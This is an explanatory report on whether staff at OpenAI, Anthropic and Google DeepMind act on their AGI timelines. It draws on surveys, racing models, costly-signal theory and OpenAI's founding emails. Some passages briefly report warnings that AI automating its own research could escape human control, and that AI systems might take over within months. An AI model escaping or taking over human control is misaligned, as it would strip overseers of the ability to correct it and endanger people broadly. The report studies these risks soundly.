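# Do AI lab insiders act on their AGI timelines? Evidence from lab histories, surveys and money

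## The question and how it can be tested

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which make ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, all aim to build AI that can do most of the work people do. Their leaders have said for some time that it is close. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) collects some of their forecasts. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote that AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields could come "as early as 2026". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought human-level AI was probably three to five years away, and Sam Altman of OpenAI said his company was confident it knew how to build it.

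Some people at these companies also think the result could be deadly. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reported that two colleagues publicly backed him. Evan Hubinger, who leads research there on alignment (getting AI systems to act as their makers intend), put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years above 10%. Samuel Marks, who leads work on overseeing AI, said that more senior employees are generally more worried. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), published the same month, warned that humanity could lose control of superhuman AI if AI systems take over the research that produces their successors.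 Its co-authors include Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, whose employers are both automating that research. At Anthropic, the share of research and development work that AI did with only broad human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% by August.

Most of the people who give these warnings keep building the technology, even though several of the companies' leaders called in 2026 for a slower pace. They may not believe what they say. Or they may believe it but act as they would without the belief, because rivals and investors leave them little choice. The belief may also be why they build, since someone who thinks the technology is coming regardless may want to be the one who makes it.

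### AGI, timelines and two kinds of belief

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches or exceeds humans at most cognitive or economically valuable work. The definition is loose, and companies differ over it. Asked on the radio programme Science Friday what AGI means, the journalist Will Heaven first said he had no idea, then described a system that can do a wide range of cognitive tasks as well as a human. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum define it more strictly, as a system at least as good as the most competent humans in every cognitive domain. A speaker can therefore forecast AGI years earlier by using a looser definition, without changing their mind about the technology. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) suggests that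 it might be as far above people as people are above frogs or fieldmice.

A timeline is a person's probability distribution over the date when AGI or a similar milestone arrives. People usually shorten it to the year by which they think the milestone is 50% likely, which leaves out the rest of the distribution. Two researchers may both name 2032, while one gives a 30% chance of AGI by 2028 and the other gives 5%. The first has much more reason to hurry now. A timeline is also different from an estimate of danger, since someone can expect AGI in 2028 and think it will be perfectly safe.

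An insider is an employee, founder or executive of a lab, meaning a company that trains the most capable AI models. An insider's stated belief is what they say they expect, in public or in private, as when a researcher tells a newspaper that AGI is three years off. Their revealed belief is what they expect as implied by a choice that requires a sacrifice, such as spending their retirement savings because they expect AGI within three years.

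### What a short timeline could change

A lab that expects AGI in three years has little time left to learn how to control it, which is a reason to move people and computing power onto safety now. But safety research may depend on advanced systems, both as objects of study and as researchers, in which case building faster also lets that research happen sooner. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue against building faster on these grounds, because if development runs twice as fast, researchers have half as long to work with each generation of systems before the next one replaces it.

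A lab that expects AGI soon might similarly hide its best model to get ahead, or sell it to pay for the next one. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from labs, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025, and asked whether labs would release models able to speed up AI research. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, half expected labs to keep such models internal and a fifth expected public release. The most common reason given for secrecy, in 12 interviews, was that a released model would also help competitors. In 10 interviews, participants cited a shortage of compute, the computing power that trains and runs AI models, because chips that serve customers cannot run experiments. One participant guessed that $100,000 of compute might replace $1 million of researchers' salaries.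 Participants in 10 interviews cited money as a reason to release models. A startup founder thought that people overrate the chance of secrecy, because labs "need to raise another $20 billion every year" and must show investors growing revenue.

Spending is the clearest case. A lab confident that AGI is near has reason to order chips and data centres before it has customers for them. Chan and colleagues note that the leading AI companies are deploying more capital, as a share of US output, than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme combined. A lab that makes the same forecast with less confidence has reason to keep some cash back, since it could run out of money before the revenue comes if it is wrong by a few years.

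Calls for regulation are harder to interpret. A lab that fears AGI but does not trust its rivals to slow down could sensibly race while lobbying for a rule that binds everyone. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) gives some support to this position. In its economic model of three competing labs, one lab slowing down alone achieves much less than a common rule, because its rivals slow down only partly. Critics of Anthropic and OpenAI see the same lobbying as an attempt to win rules that favour the two biggest companies.

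### The same timeline, opposite actions

Two labs that agree about when AGI will arrive can reasonably do opposite things, as a small model with invented numbers shows. A lab values winning the race safely at 1, a rival's safe win at v, and a catastrophe at 0. If it is careful, it has a 50% chance of winning and a 5% risk of catastrophe. If it goes fast, these rise to 70% and 15%. The value of each choice is the chance of avoiding catastrophe multiplied by the average value of the outcome if catastrophe is avoided.

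| Worth of a rival's win | Careful | Fast |
|---|---|---|
| v = 0.8 | 0.95 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8) = **0.855** | 0.85 × (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.8) = 0.799 |
| v = 0.2 | 0.95 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.570 | 0.85 × (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.2) = **0.646** |

A lab should be careful if it would be nearly as happy to see its rival win, but should go fast if it dreads that outcome, even though going fast triples the risk. Going fast is the better choice when v is below about 0.55, assuming the lab's own care determines the risk whoever wins. If a rival's win always carries a 15% risk, that threshold rises to about 0.71, because the lab's caution then protects nobody when it loses. Distrust of a rival's safety work is therefore a reason to hurry, separate from any dislike of the rival.

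The model follows *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which works out the general case. In that paper, "enmity", e, is the difference in value to a team between its own success and a rival's, so v is 1 − e. Each of n teams has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its AI then turns out well with probability s. Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Cutting safety by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. The cut also raises the risk of disaster by ε in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway. The gain and loss balance at s = μ/(en), capped at 1. With three teams and μ = 1, an enmity of 0.2 gives complete safety, while an enmity of 0.8 gives a safety level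 of 0.42 and a 58% chance of disaster.

That formula contains no date, but a timeline can enter the smaller model as p, the probability that the race ends within the years the lab is planning for. If nothing else depends on the choice, p multiplies the value of both options equally, so a higher p raises the stakes without changing which option is better. But p can change the decision if the choice also affects ordinary business. Suppose being careful loses the lab 0.02 in sales, whether or not AGI comes. With v = 0.8, being careful gains the lab 0.056 × p before that loss, so the lab goes fast at p = 10% and is careful at p = 50%. With v = 0.2, the lab goes fast at every p, so an outsider can't learn anything about its timeline from its speed. Such a lab's timeline would show only in kinds of speed that lose money unless AGI arrives, such as building data centres that ordinary sales could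 never pay for. In general, a lab's conduct is evidence about its timeline only where ordinary commercial incentives favour doing something else.

### Cheap talk and costly signals

Cheap talk is a statement that the speaker loses nothing by making, even if it is false. Most public forecasts of AGI come close to this. An executive who wrongly predicts AGI within three years may lose some credibility later, but may attract investors and recruits in the meantime. A costly signal is an act that someone would lose a lot by taking if they did not hold the belief it expresses.

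The idea comes largely from the study of diplomacy, where governments try to work out whether a threat or a promise is serious. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, CSET for short, applied it to AI in a 2023 brief. Their costly signals are statements or actions for which the sender pays a political, reputational or monetary price on failing to follow through. They describe four mechanisms:

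- Tying hands means making a commitment before an audience that will punish a breach, such as a public promise to test models.
- Sunk costs fall at the start, as with a large investment in testing facilities.
- Installment costs fall later and keep falling, as when a company submits to continuing verification of its systems.
- Reducible costs also come up front, but the sender can earn them back. Research that makes models easier to interpret is one example, since it may also make them better products.

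The mechanisms are not equally convincing for a lab. A promise constrains a company only if someone can notice a breach and penalize it, and a company that wrote its own promise can usually rewrite it. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) describes part of this problem as "fakeability", meaning how hard it is to send a signal without doing the thing it stands for. For example, announcing a safety team is easier than staffing one. The same act can also have different motives depending on context. A lab that withholds a model may be protecting the public or its own lead, and participants interviewed by Field and colleagues gave both reasons.

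An act is stronger evidence of belief the likelier believers are to do it compared with non-believers. Expense alone is not enough, because sceptics do expensive things too. Suppose, again with invented percentages, that an observer sees a 50% chance that an executive really expects AGI within five years. If 80% of executives who believe this and 60% of those who don't would expand their data centres, an expansion raises the observer's estimate only to 57%. If 40% of believers and 5% of non-believers would give up a profitable product to prepare for AGI, doing so raises the estimate to 89%. Inaction is weak evidence of disbelief. An executive who keeps the product lowers the estimate only to about 39%, because most believers would keep it too.

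### What else could explain the conduct

Competition is the explanation insiders most often give. In its simplest form it is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. In Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's example, a side gets 4 if it races alone, 3 if both hold back, 2 if both race, and 0 if it holds back while the other races. They think mutual racing is so dangerous that each side should get only 1 for it. The dilemma remains because 1 still beats 0, and they argue against racing mainly by claiming that each side can influence what the other does.

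Gan tries to measure the effect with a model of three labs. They take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses top experts in every field. Under a common rule they would take 69 months. The labs go faster than the rule partly because each wants commercial leadership, and partly because each counts only its own share of the danger it creates. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75%, the contest for leadership accounts for 65% of the extra risk on average. But Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then sets the strength of the contest so that the labs race at that speed. Competition therefore in effect accounts for whatever the other causes leave unexplained. If the chance of catastrophe is below about 12%, the labs race that fast or faster with no contest at all. Hubinger's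 "more than 10%" is a minimum and covers a different period, but it is close enough to 12% that a lab with such a belief may not need much pressure from rivals to behave as labs do.

Other theorists disagree about whether fear can stop a race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) concludes that it cannot, because the catastrophe hits every player whoever causes it and so doesn't affect the choice between moving first and waiting. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses payoffs much like those in the table above but finds that self-interest can lead countries to a moratorium. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that care only about profit and can observe each other's progress. When the danger is low, both race. When it is high, the leading firm pauses to let safety research catch up, because a disaster would end its own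 profits too. In between, either racing or pausing can sustain itself. Restraint is harder when capabilities are hidden. So "competition forced us" is an incomplete answer from someone who says the danger is very high. They would also have to claim, for example, that rivals disagree about the danger or can't see what the others are doing.

A more cynical explanation is that the belief is mostly advertising, driven by profit. Serazio (2026), in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, argues that a warning of extinction also advertises how powerful the product is. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, replies that experts with no tie to the companies are just as concerned, and that the companies' leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies to promote. Those early warnings are strong evidence that the founders were sincere when they began,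 but weaker evidence about what they do now, since a sincere belief can still be useful for raising money. Coxon says that executives voice more fear in private than to the press, which is the opposite of what one would expect from a publicity campaign, though this is the testimony of one former employee, backed by two colleagues.

Labs may also employ many people who believe in short timelines because those people are more likely to apply. People at labs told Field and colleagues that "deep believers" often leave universities to join them. In that case, short timelines explain who works at a lab but may explain little about how the lab behaves. The interviews are weak evidence for any numerical claim, because only 25 of the 182 people invited took part and some came through personal recommendations.

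People could also form the belief after taking the job. A well-paid engineer has a motive to conclude that AGI is coming whatever he does, and that it is better built by his employer than by someone worse. Colleagues who agree make this easier to believe. Academics face similar pressure in the other direction, and a participant in the interviews said that those who raise the idea of explosive AI progress risk being thought cranks. A more flattering explanation of lab researchers' belief is that they have watched the technology improve from close up and have seen earlier objections fail. Dates help to separate these explanations, because a forecast that someone wrote down years before joining a lab cannot be a rationalisation of the work there.

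### Five questions for each case

Because one act can fit several of these explanations, a single case rarely settles much. The same five questions make the cases comparable.

1. **What did the person or company believe, and is there private evidence of it?** Emails, court exhibits and internal memos count for more than interviews, because their authors did not write them for investors or the public. The date of the statement matters, and so does the definition of AGI behind it.
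2. **What did the belief imply?** The answer has to include what the person thought of the danger and of their rivals, since a short timeline on its own recommends neither speed nor care.
3. **What did they do?** A plan or a pledge is only a statement until someone staffs it, pays for it or keeps it when keeping it is inconvenient.
4. **What did it cost?** The relevant cost is the one that a person without the belief would have refused to pay, in money, market position, status or freedom to change course later.
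5. **What else explains it?** If a company that expected nothing more than a large and growing software market would have done the same, the act says little about AGI.

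## What insiders say they expect, and whether surveys link it to conduct

Nobody seems to have published a survey of a representative sample of staff at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind on when they expect AGI. The nearest figures come from small polls at organisations close to the labs and from larger panels in which lab staff are a minority.

### Polls close to the labs

METR is a non-profit that tests what AI models can do, so its staff see more of the labs' work than most outsiders. Jurkovic, a METR intern, polled colleagues and reported that more than half of the employees had a median AGI timeline before the end of 2030. The poll defined AGI as AI able to automate 95% of the fully remote jobs that existed in 2023. When a commenter asked for a figure covering nearly all employees, Jurkovic guessed that around 80% had medians before 2030, but warned that the method "wasn't super robust".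 The definition is also loose, because some people think AI could already do many remote jobs, as another commenter pointed out.

Conjecture (2023), a London AI company, polled its own staff in April 2023. Twenty-three people replied, 18 of them to the question on AGI, and most named either 2030 or 2035. Their medians all fell between 2027 and 2035, but the year by which they thought AGI 75% likely ranged from 2029 to 2300. The company suspected that employees had anchored on the forecast of 2031 from Metaculus, a public forecasting site. The median respondent gave a 70% chance that people would fail to control advanced AI and that this would cause extinction or something similarly permanent, and nobody gave less than 10%. Short timelines and extreme fear were therefore both normal at one small AI company in 2023, but the poll is weak evidence about the large labs now.

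### Larger panels, later dates

The larger panels give much later dates, partly because they are asked about more capable AI. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) repeatedly surveys AI scientists, industry staff, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions). The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers the survey wave of 20 April to 11 May 2026. To count as AGI, an AI system on the market had to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster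 in 2047.

The 2050 median therefore leaves out the 20% chance that the panel never agrees this century. Including it moves the experts' even-odds year to somewhere in the late 2050s. The question's wording also makes the date later, since a majority of experts may take years to accept that AGI has arrived. The Forecasting Research Institute had earlier revised its launch report for LEAP after critics found an error in how it presented a similar question, which also asked panelists to predict the panel's verdict.

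The panel may be underestimating the pace of AI progress. When the survey opened, the longest software tasks that AI could complete 80% of the time took a human expert 1.5 hours. The median expert expected this to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

The published highlights of that wave do not separate company staff from other experts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025), which covers the first waves, found no systematic differences between the forecasts of computer scientists, economists, industry professionals and policy professionals. But the median expert expected significantly less progress than the leaders of the top AI companies, so executives' forecasts may be a poor guide to what people in the industry think. Even some researchers who take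 fast progress seriously think those forecasts are too early. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, a researcher at the AI safety non-profit gave Anthropic's prediction about a 6% chance of coming true.

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) found similar caution in a survey run between October 2025 and February 2026. The sample included 27 people from companies that develop or apply the most capable models, and most results combine them with 25 policy researchers. One of the survey's three scenarios for 2030 comes close to AGI, with AI surpassing people at most cognitive and physical tasks. Every group thought it the least likely of the three, and the middle half of the combined AI group gave it a 5% to 20% chance. That group's median forecast for US economic growth up to 2030 was 2.5% a year, about the current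 rate. But only about 3% of the experts contacted completed the survey, which took eight hours on average and paid $100 an hour. Few senior lab researchers seem likely to accept those terms.

In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, the median respondent expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2047, but did not expect every occupation to be fully automatable until 2116, as Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) recount in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. Both questions were about what would be feasible, not what businesses would adopt. They differed mainly in that one was about tasks and the other about occupations, which hardly seems enough to explain a gap of 69 years. A year earlier, the two medians were 2060 and 2164. Because answers vary this much with wording and date, they can't show whether lab staff in 2026 are more or less bullish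 than other researchers unless both groups answer the same question at the same time.

### The forecasts of November 2026

On 10 November 2026 the AI Futures Project began forecasting much earlier dates for advanced AI. Its members do not speak for any lab, but one of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, used to work at OpenAI, and the new evidence came from inside Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless labs deliberately slow down. They define this as AI good enough that a company would rather have only AI researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Less than three months earlier Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given only a 50% chance that the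 superhuman researcher would arrive before 2029.

Their main reason was a METR report. METR had spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic using internal data and staff interviews, the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026). METR estimated that since October 2025 the models' combined score on a set of tests had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It guessed that by October 2026 AI accounted for about 80% of the extra speed. These figures imply that AI alone had raised the pace to 1 + 0.8 × 0.9, or about 1.7 times the old rate. Such a speed-up by November had less than a 4% chance under even the most aggressive of the forecasters' earlier models.

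The 1.7 figure is uncertain. Under other assumptions about the difficulty of the tests, METR got anything from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, and at 1.1 the same calculation puts AI's contribution at only 8%. METR also concluded that faster growth in training compute could not explain the change, but removed the supporting evidence from the public version of its report. The forecast does not depend entirely on the estimate of AI's contribution, though. Lifland and colleagues also tried simpler methods, such as extending the recent rate of progress in a straight line, and these gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028.

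These forecasters have revised their timelines in both directions. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) put the full automation of coding 3–5 years later than the group's previous model had. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for that milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported that by August the group's timelines had become only slightly shorter. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo also estimated that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, *AI 2027*. They later raised that estimate to about 75%.

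Other people's forecasts moved in much the same way. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) follows named forecasters and finds that several, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic, moved their dates later during 2025. Everyone in the sample who changed their forecast between January and April 2026 moved it earlier. FutureSearch also notes that most famous people in AI rarely give precise forecasts or update them. After METR's report, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano warned that AI systems might take over within 6–12 months, according to Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), which also discusses the many people who remain sceptical.

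This instability makes it harder to test whether insiders act on their forecasts. A lab signs contracts for data centres years ahead and can't rewrite them each time its chief executive's median forecast moves by 18 months. If its plans stayed the same throughout 2026, forecasts may not affect them, or the lab may have planned for a wide range of dates from the start.

### Who joins a lab and who stays

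Even in a perfect survey of lab employees, the results would depend on who joins and stays as well as on what employees learn at the lab. Suppose that 20% of AI researchers expect AGI within five years, and that they are four times as likely as the rest to join a lab. Half of the lab's new staff will then hold that view before they have seen anything inside. If 10% of this group and 20% of the other staff leave each year without being replaced, the group's share rises to 59% after three years. An outsider who saw 20% among researchers in general and 59% at the lab might conclude that the lab's secret results were convincing people, even though nobody in this example changed their mind.

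These numbers are invented, but the process seems to be real. Lab staff interviewed by Field and colleagues described "deep believers" moving from universities to labs. The interviews also suggested that people tend to think like others at the same kind of institution. Current lab researchers mostly saw a clear path to AI that automates AI research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. One lab researcher said that discussion of such scenarios is "encouraged by the top", whereas in a university people might lose their funding for it. New employees may therefore pick up their colleagues' timelines through conformity, which a single survey can't separate from selection or from learning.

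Departures can also have the opposite effect. Someone who expects AGI soon and thinks it will be catastrophic may be more likely to resign than a colleague who sees the lab as an ordinary software business. The remaining staff would then be calmer, on average, than everyone the lab had hired, and a survey of current staff would understate how much fear the work produces.

Selection by timeline seems stronger in some organisations than in others. LEAP's industry professionals did not give clearly earlier dates than its economists, as they should have if selection dominated the whole industry, though "industry professional" may be too broad a category to show what happens inside three or four labs. Organisations such as METR and Conjecture, which attract people already worried about advanced AI, probably select more strongly than the research division of a large technology company. Sarma and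 colleagues add that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, often disagree widely about timelines, so neither selection nor evidence produces a uniform view.

The best remedy would be to ask people for a forecast when they apply for a job at a lab and again each year after they join. Comparing applicants' forecasts with those of other researchers would show whether they differ before joining, and following the same employees would show whether the work changes their minds. A lab may already do this, but none has published the results.

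### Do people with short timelines forecast better?

If people hold short timelines because they understand the technology better, they might also predict its near future better. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared 421 people who had forecast how AI would develop in 2025. Half of them expected machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. For forecasts on five benchmarks related to AI research, the mean score was −0.014 among people with dates up to 2030 and +0.059 among those with later dates. Higher scores are better, and individual scores ran from about −6 to 2. If the two groups were equally skilled, a gap at least this large would appear by chance 39% of the time.

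Both groups were fairly good at this. The median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the best AI scored 40.7%. The forecasters were too cautious on a set of cybersecurity tasks, forecasting 62% when the actual score was 82%. They were much too cautious about revenue, expecting OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined annualised $16 billion by the end of 2025, when the actual figure was $30.4 billion.

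The tie over one year counts against treating a short timeline as a sign of expertise in itself, but it does not show that both groups are equally right about AGI. People often agree on benchmark scores but disagree about what the scores mean. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, whose timelines differ by decades largely because Erdil thinks benchmarks are a poor measure of progress towards AGI. Most of the forecasters were also not insiders. They came through social media and a newsletter, and those with experience in AI mostly had five years or less.

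### An experiment that varied the date

None of these surveys shows whether a shorter timeline changes what anyone does. The most direct test would be to give people different timelines at random and observe how they act. The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang ran a similar experiment in March 2024, but they studied members of the public and measured opinions. Their results appeared in *The Journal of Politics*, and UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) includes the abstract.

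A survey experiment randomly assigned 2,440 US adults to four groups. Three groups read a short text in which experts predicted that machine learning and robotics could replace workers in many professions, from software engineers and legal clerks to teachers and nurses. The predicted year was 2026, 2030 or 2060, depending on the group. The control group received no date. Participants then estimated when AI would automate their own job and other people's, and said how confident and how worried they were. They also gave their views on policies including retraining, a universal basic income and limits on automation.

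Shorter timelines generally did not raise concern about job loss, and they did not raise support for the policies. When Menon and Zhang pooled the three groups that had read a forecast, these participants were more concerned about unemployment from technology than the control group, but their policy preferences were the same. Only the most distant date, 2060, significantly raised worry about job loss on its own. UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) suggests that people may have found the 2060 forecast more believable than a warning of imminent upheaval.

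The sample was large enough that the experiment would probably have detected a large effect of the date, but it could easily have missed one of three or four percentage points. If the groups were of equal size, each had 610 people, and a comparison of any two would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.16 standard deviations, or about eight percentage points on a yes-or-no question that divides people evenly.

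The bigger problem in applying this experiment to labs is that the texts barely changed what people believed. Participants who read a forecast moved their own estimates somewhat earlier at most, and Menon and Zhang described these expectations as stubborn. Because the experiment mainly tested whether a paragraph from unnamed experts can give someone a new timeline, it could not show what happens to people who already expect AGI in three years and have organised their thinking around it.

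Lab employees differ from this sample in other ways that could make a timeline matter more to them. They can move to a safety team, change their research or resign, while a nurse who expects automation in 2030 can do little about it except vote. They can also use work they have seen to judge whether a forecast is credible. But their salaries and shares give them a reason to carry on whatever they expect. The experiment was about jobs, and a forecast of catastrophe might affect people differently. At most, the experiment is evidence against the assumption that a nearer date automatically produces more urgency.

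### What lab researchers say about their own choices

Interviews get closer to the relevant people than surveys do, but the samples are small and the answers can't be verified. The journalist Jasmine Sun has held hour-long, off-the-record conversations with researchers at leading labs. In an interview recorded on 4 June 2026, she told Qureshi that she asks them what advice they would give an ordinary 17-year-old with average grades. Almost all said they had no idea, and most expected AI to displace large numbers of workers within a few years. She heard this from libertarians, people on the left and people with no interest in politics.

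Sun found several reasons why they keep building anyway. Some are optimistic about what AI will do for humanity, and some think its arrival is inevitable. Others want to secure their own future before AI creates a "permanent underclass" of people with no valuable work to sell. For this last group, a short timeline is a reason to take a lab job, because there may be little time left to earn money from human work. A few influential people in the field told Sun that they didn't care whether humans stay in charge, or would even prefer AI to run things, but she does not think this view is common in the labs.

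Sun also writes that "doomer" has become an insult in Silicon Valley for people who want to slow down. She thinks this steers impressionable young people away from safety work and towards building more capable systems, although it affects technical safety research less than other kinds. If she is right, two graduates with identical timelines may choose different jobs because of what their friends admire, which would weaken the link between belief and conduct even if both are sincere.

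She doesn't report how many interviews she did or how many people gave each answer, and nobody else can check what people told her in confidence. Confidentiality makes dishonest promotion less likely, because a researcher gains little by advertising the company's product to a journalist who won't name them. But people may still give flattering reasons for their own choices.

Field and colleagues' interviews are more systematic. Of their 25 participants, 20 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Seven participants worked at leading labs at the time, and four more used to. The interviewers asked what participants expected, how companies would deploy their models and which rules would help, but did not set out to record whether participants had changed projects, refused work or left a job because of their views. Field and colleagues also cite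 two earlier interview studies, with eight and five researchers, which dealt mainly with forecasts and the bottlenecks to automation.

### The missing study

As of December 2026, no published panel seems to track both the timelines and the decisions of the same insiders over time. LEAP comes closest, since it surveys the same experts for three years and includes people from industry. Over nine months, the share of its experts who thought the most likely outcome for 2040 was that AI would be a "technology of the century", like electricity, rose from 38% to 53%. But LEAP collects only forecasts, so it does not show whether the experts who came to expect a greater impact then acted differently.

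METR's November report would be a good occasion to test whether insiders act on their timelines. It gave many people a reason to shorten their timelines at the same time, and LEAP already holds its members' earlier forecasts. A follow-up could ask members who work at labs for new forecasts, then check over the next year whether those whose forecasts changed most were also the most likely to switch to safety research, change how they save or resign. Some would do these things for other reasons, such as a new manager or a rise in the value of their shares, so the survey would have to ask about those too.

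Such a panel would still cover only individual choices. A few founders and executives decide how many chips a company buys and whether it releases a model. A researcher who expects AGI in 2028 does not make those decisions. The founders and executives are also the least likely to fill in a survey, so the main evidence of their private beliefs is emails, memos and court exhibits.

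## OpenAI's founding, charter and retreat from openness, 2015 to 2019

Outsiders can read more private correspondence from OpenAI's founders than from any other lab's, because one founder sued another. Elon Musk co-founded OpenAI in 2015, left its board in February 2018 and later sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, over its change from a charity into a business. A jury rejected his $150 billion claim in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). According to KTVU's *Live updates*, the three-week trial included testimony about the founders' emails and co-founder Greg Brockman's private journal. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects many of the emails, and OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) quotes long passages of the journal.

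Both sides released messages that helped their case, often with parts redacted, and the founders settled some matters by phone. Many of the emails went to Musk, then the largest donor, so the senders often wanted money from him. The best evidence is therefore Brockman's journal, which he wrote for himself, and any email in which someone told Musk what he didn't want to hear.

### What the founders expected

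In May 2015 Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so he thought it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. Google had bought DeepMind, the London lab led by Demis Hassabis, the year before. Altman gave no date for AI's arrival, and his argument didn't depend on one, because fear that a rival will develop AI first is a reason to compete whether AI is near or far.

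In February 2016, Musk wrote that DeepMind's chance of creating what he called a "deep mind" within two or three years might not exceed 50%, but would probably exceed 10%. He added that it is far better to overestimate competitors than to underestimate them, so he may have given the figure partly to make his colleagues hurry. Ilya Sutskever, who led OpenAI's research, replied the same day that the field still lacked key ideas and was doing badly with language. Sutskever probably meant it, since Musk's alarm was useful to OpenAI and he had little to gain from calming Musk down.

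By July 2017 Sutskever was much more bullish. Researchers had learned to spread a single experiment over hundreds of chips, and he now thought that hardware had been the main obstacle. He told Musk and Brockman that in as little as four years, an overnight experiment might use enough compute for a real chance of "waking up to AGI", given the right algorithm. He thought finding that algorithm would take another two to four years of experiments, which puts AGI in 2023 to 2025 at the earliest. He expected the hardware to cost less than $10 billion.

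The same memo asked for more chips and more staff, so it was partly a sales pitch. But Sutskever also predicted that by the end of the following month his team would completely solve adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to fool an AI system. He expected AI to solve robotics and consistently win programming competitions within three years. None of this happened on time. Someone exaggerating on purpose doesn't usually choose a deadline seven weeks away, so he was probably just overoptimistic.

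In January 2018 Brockman wrote that he and Sutskever could convince "reputable people" that AGI might arrive within ten years, but this reflects fundraising more than his own expectations. A message from that April is better evidence of what insiders expected. Shivon Zilis, a go-between for Musk and OpenAI, passed on news from Altman that the lab's bot for the video game Dota 2 was improving sharply, and that people inside the lab worried AGI was closer than they had thought. In the charter it published the same month, OpenAI told the public only that the timeline "remains uncertain". If OpenAI had been using short timelines mainly as advertising, it would have put them in the charter.

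Sincere belief didn't always guide what the founders did. In September 2017, ten weeks after Sutskever's forecast, he and Brockman wrote to Musk and Altman about their negotiations over who would own the company. They admitted they had not seriously considered what success would mean, because doing so had seemed hubristic. Although they worked with Altman every week, they could not tell whether AGI was truly his main motivation, so they asked him that and how it related to his political goals.

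Some of the first employees gave up higher pay to join. In February 2016, Brockman sent Musk a list of rival offers, which included a verbal offer from Facebook of about $1.25 million a year to one of the founding researchers. OpenAI paid its founding team $275,000 plus a stake in Y Combinator's start-ups, which was worth roughly another $260,000 a year by Brockman's method of discounting. A researcher who gave up about $700,000 a year clearly wanted something that Facebook couldn't provide, but it might have been the mission, the colleagues or the freedom to publish.

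### Openness, and the plan to end it

OpenAI launched in December 2015 as a non-profit that intended to spread AI technology as widely as possible. Musk told Altman that the whole point of the announcement was to attract top talent. Three weeks later a critic, whose name is redacted in the court documents, warned Musk that open-sourcing AI might make the world more dangerous. Musk forwarded the message to his co-founders, and Sutskever answered the same morning.

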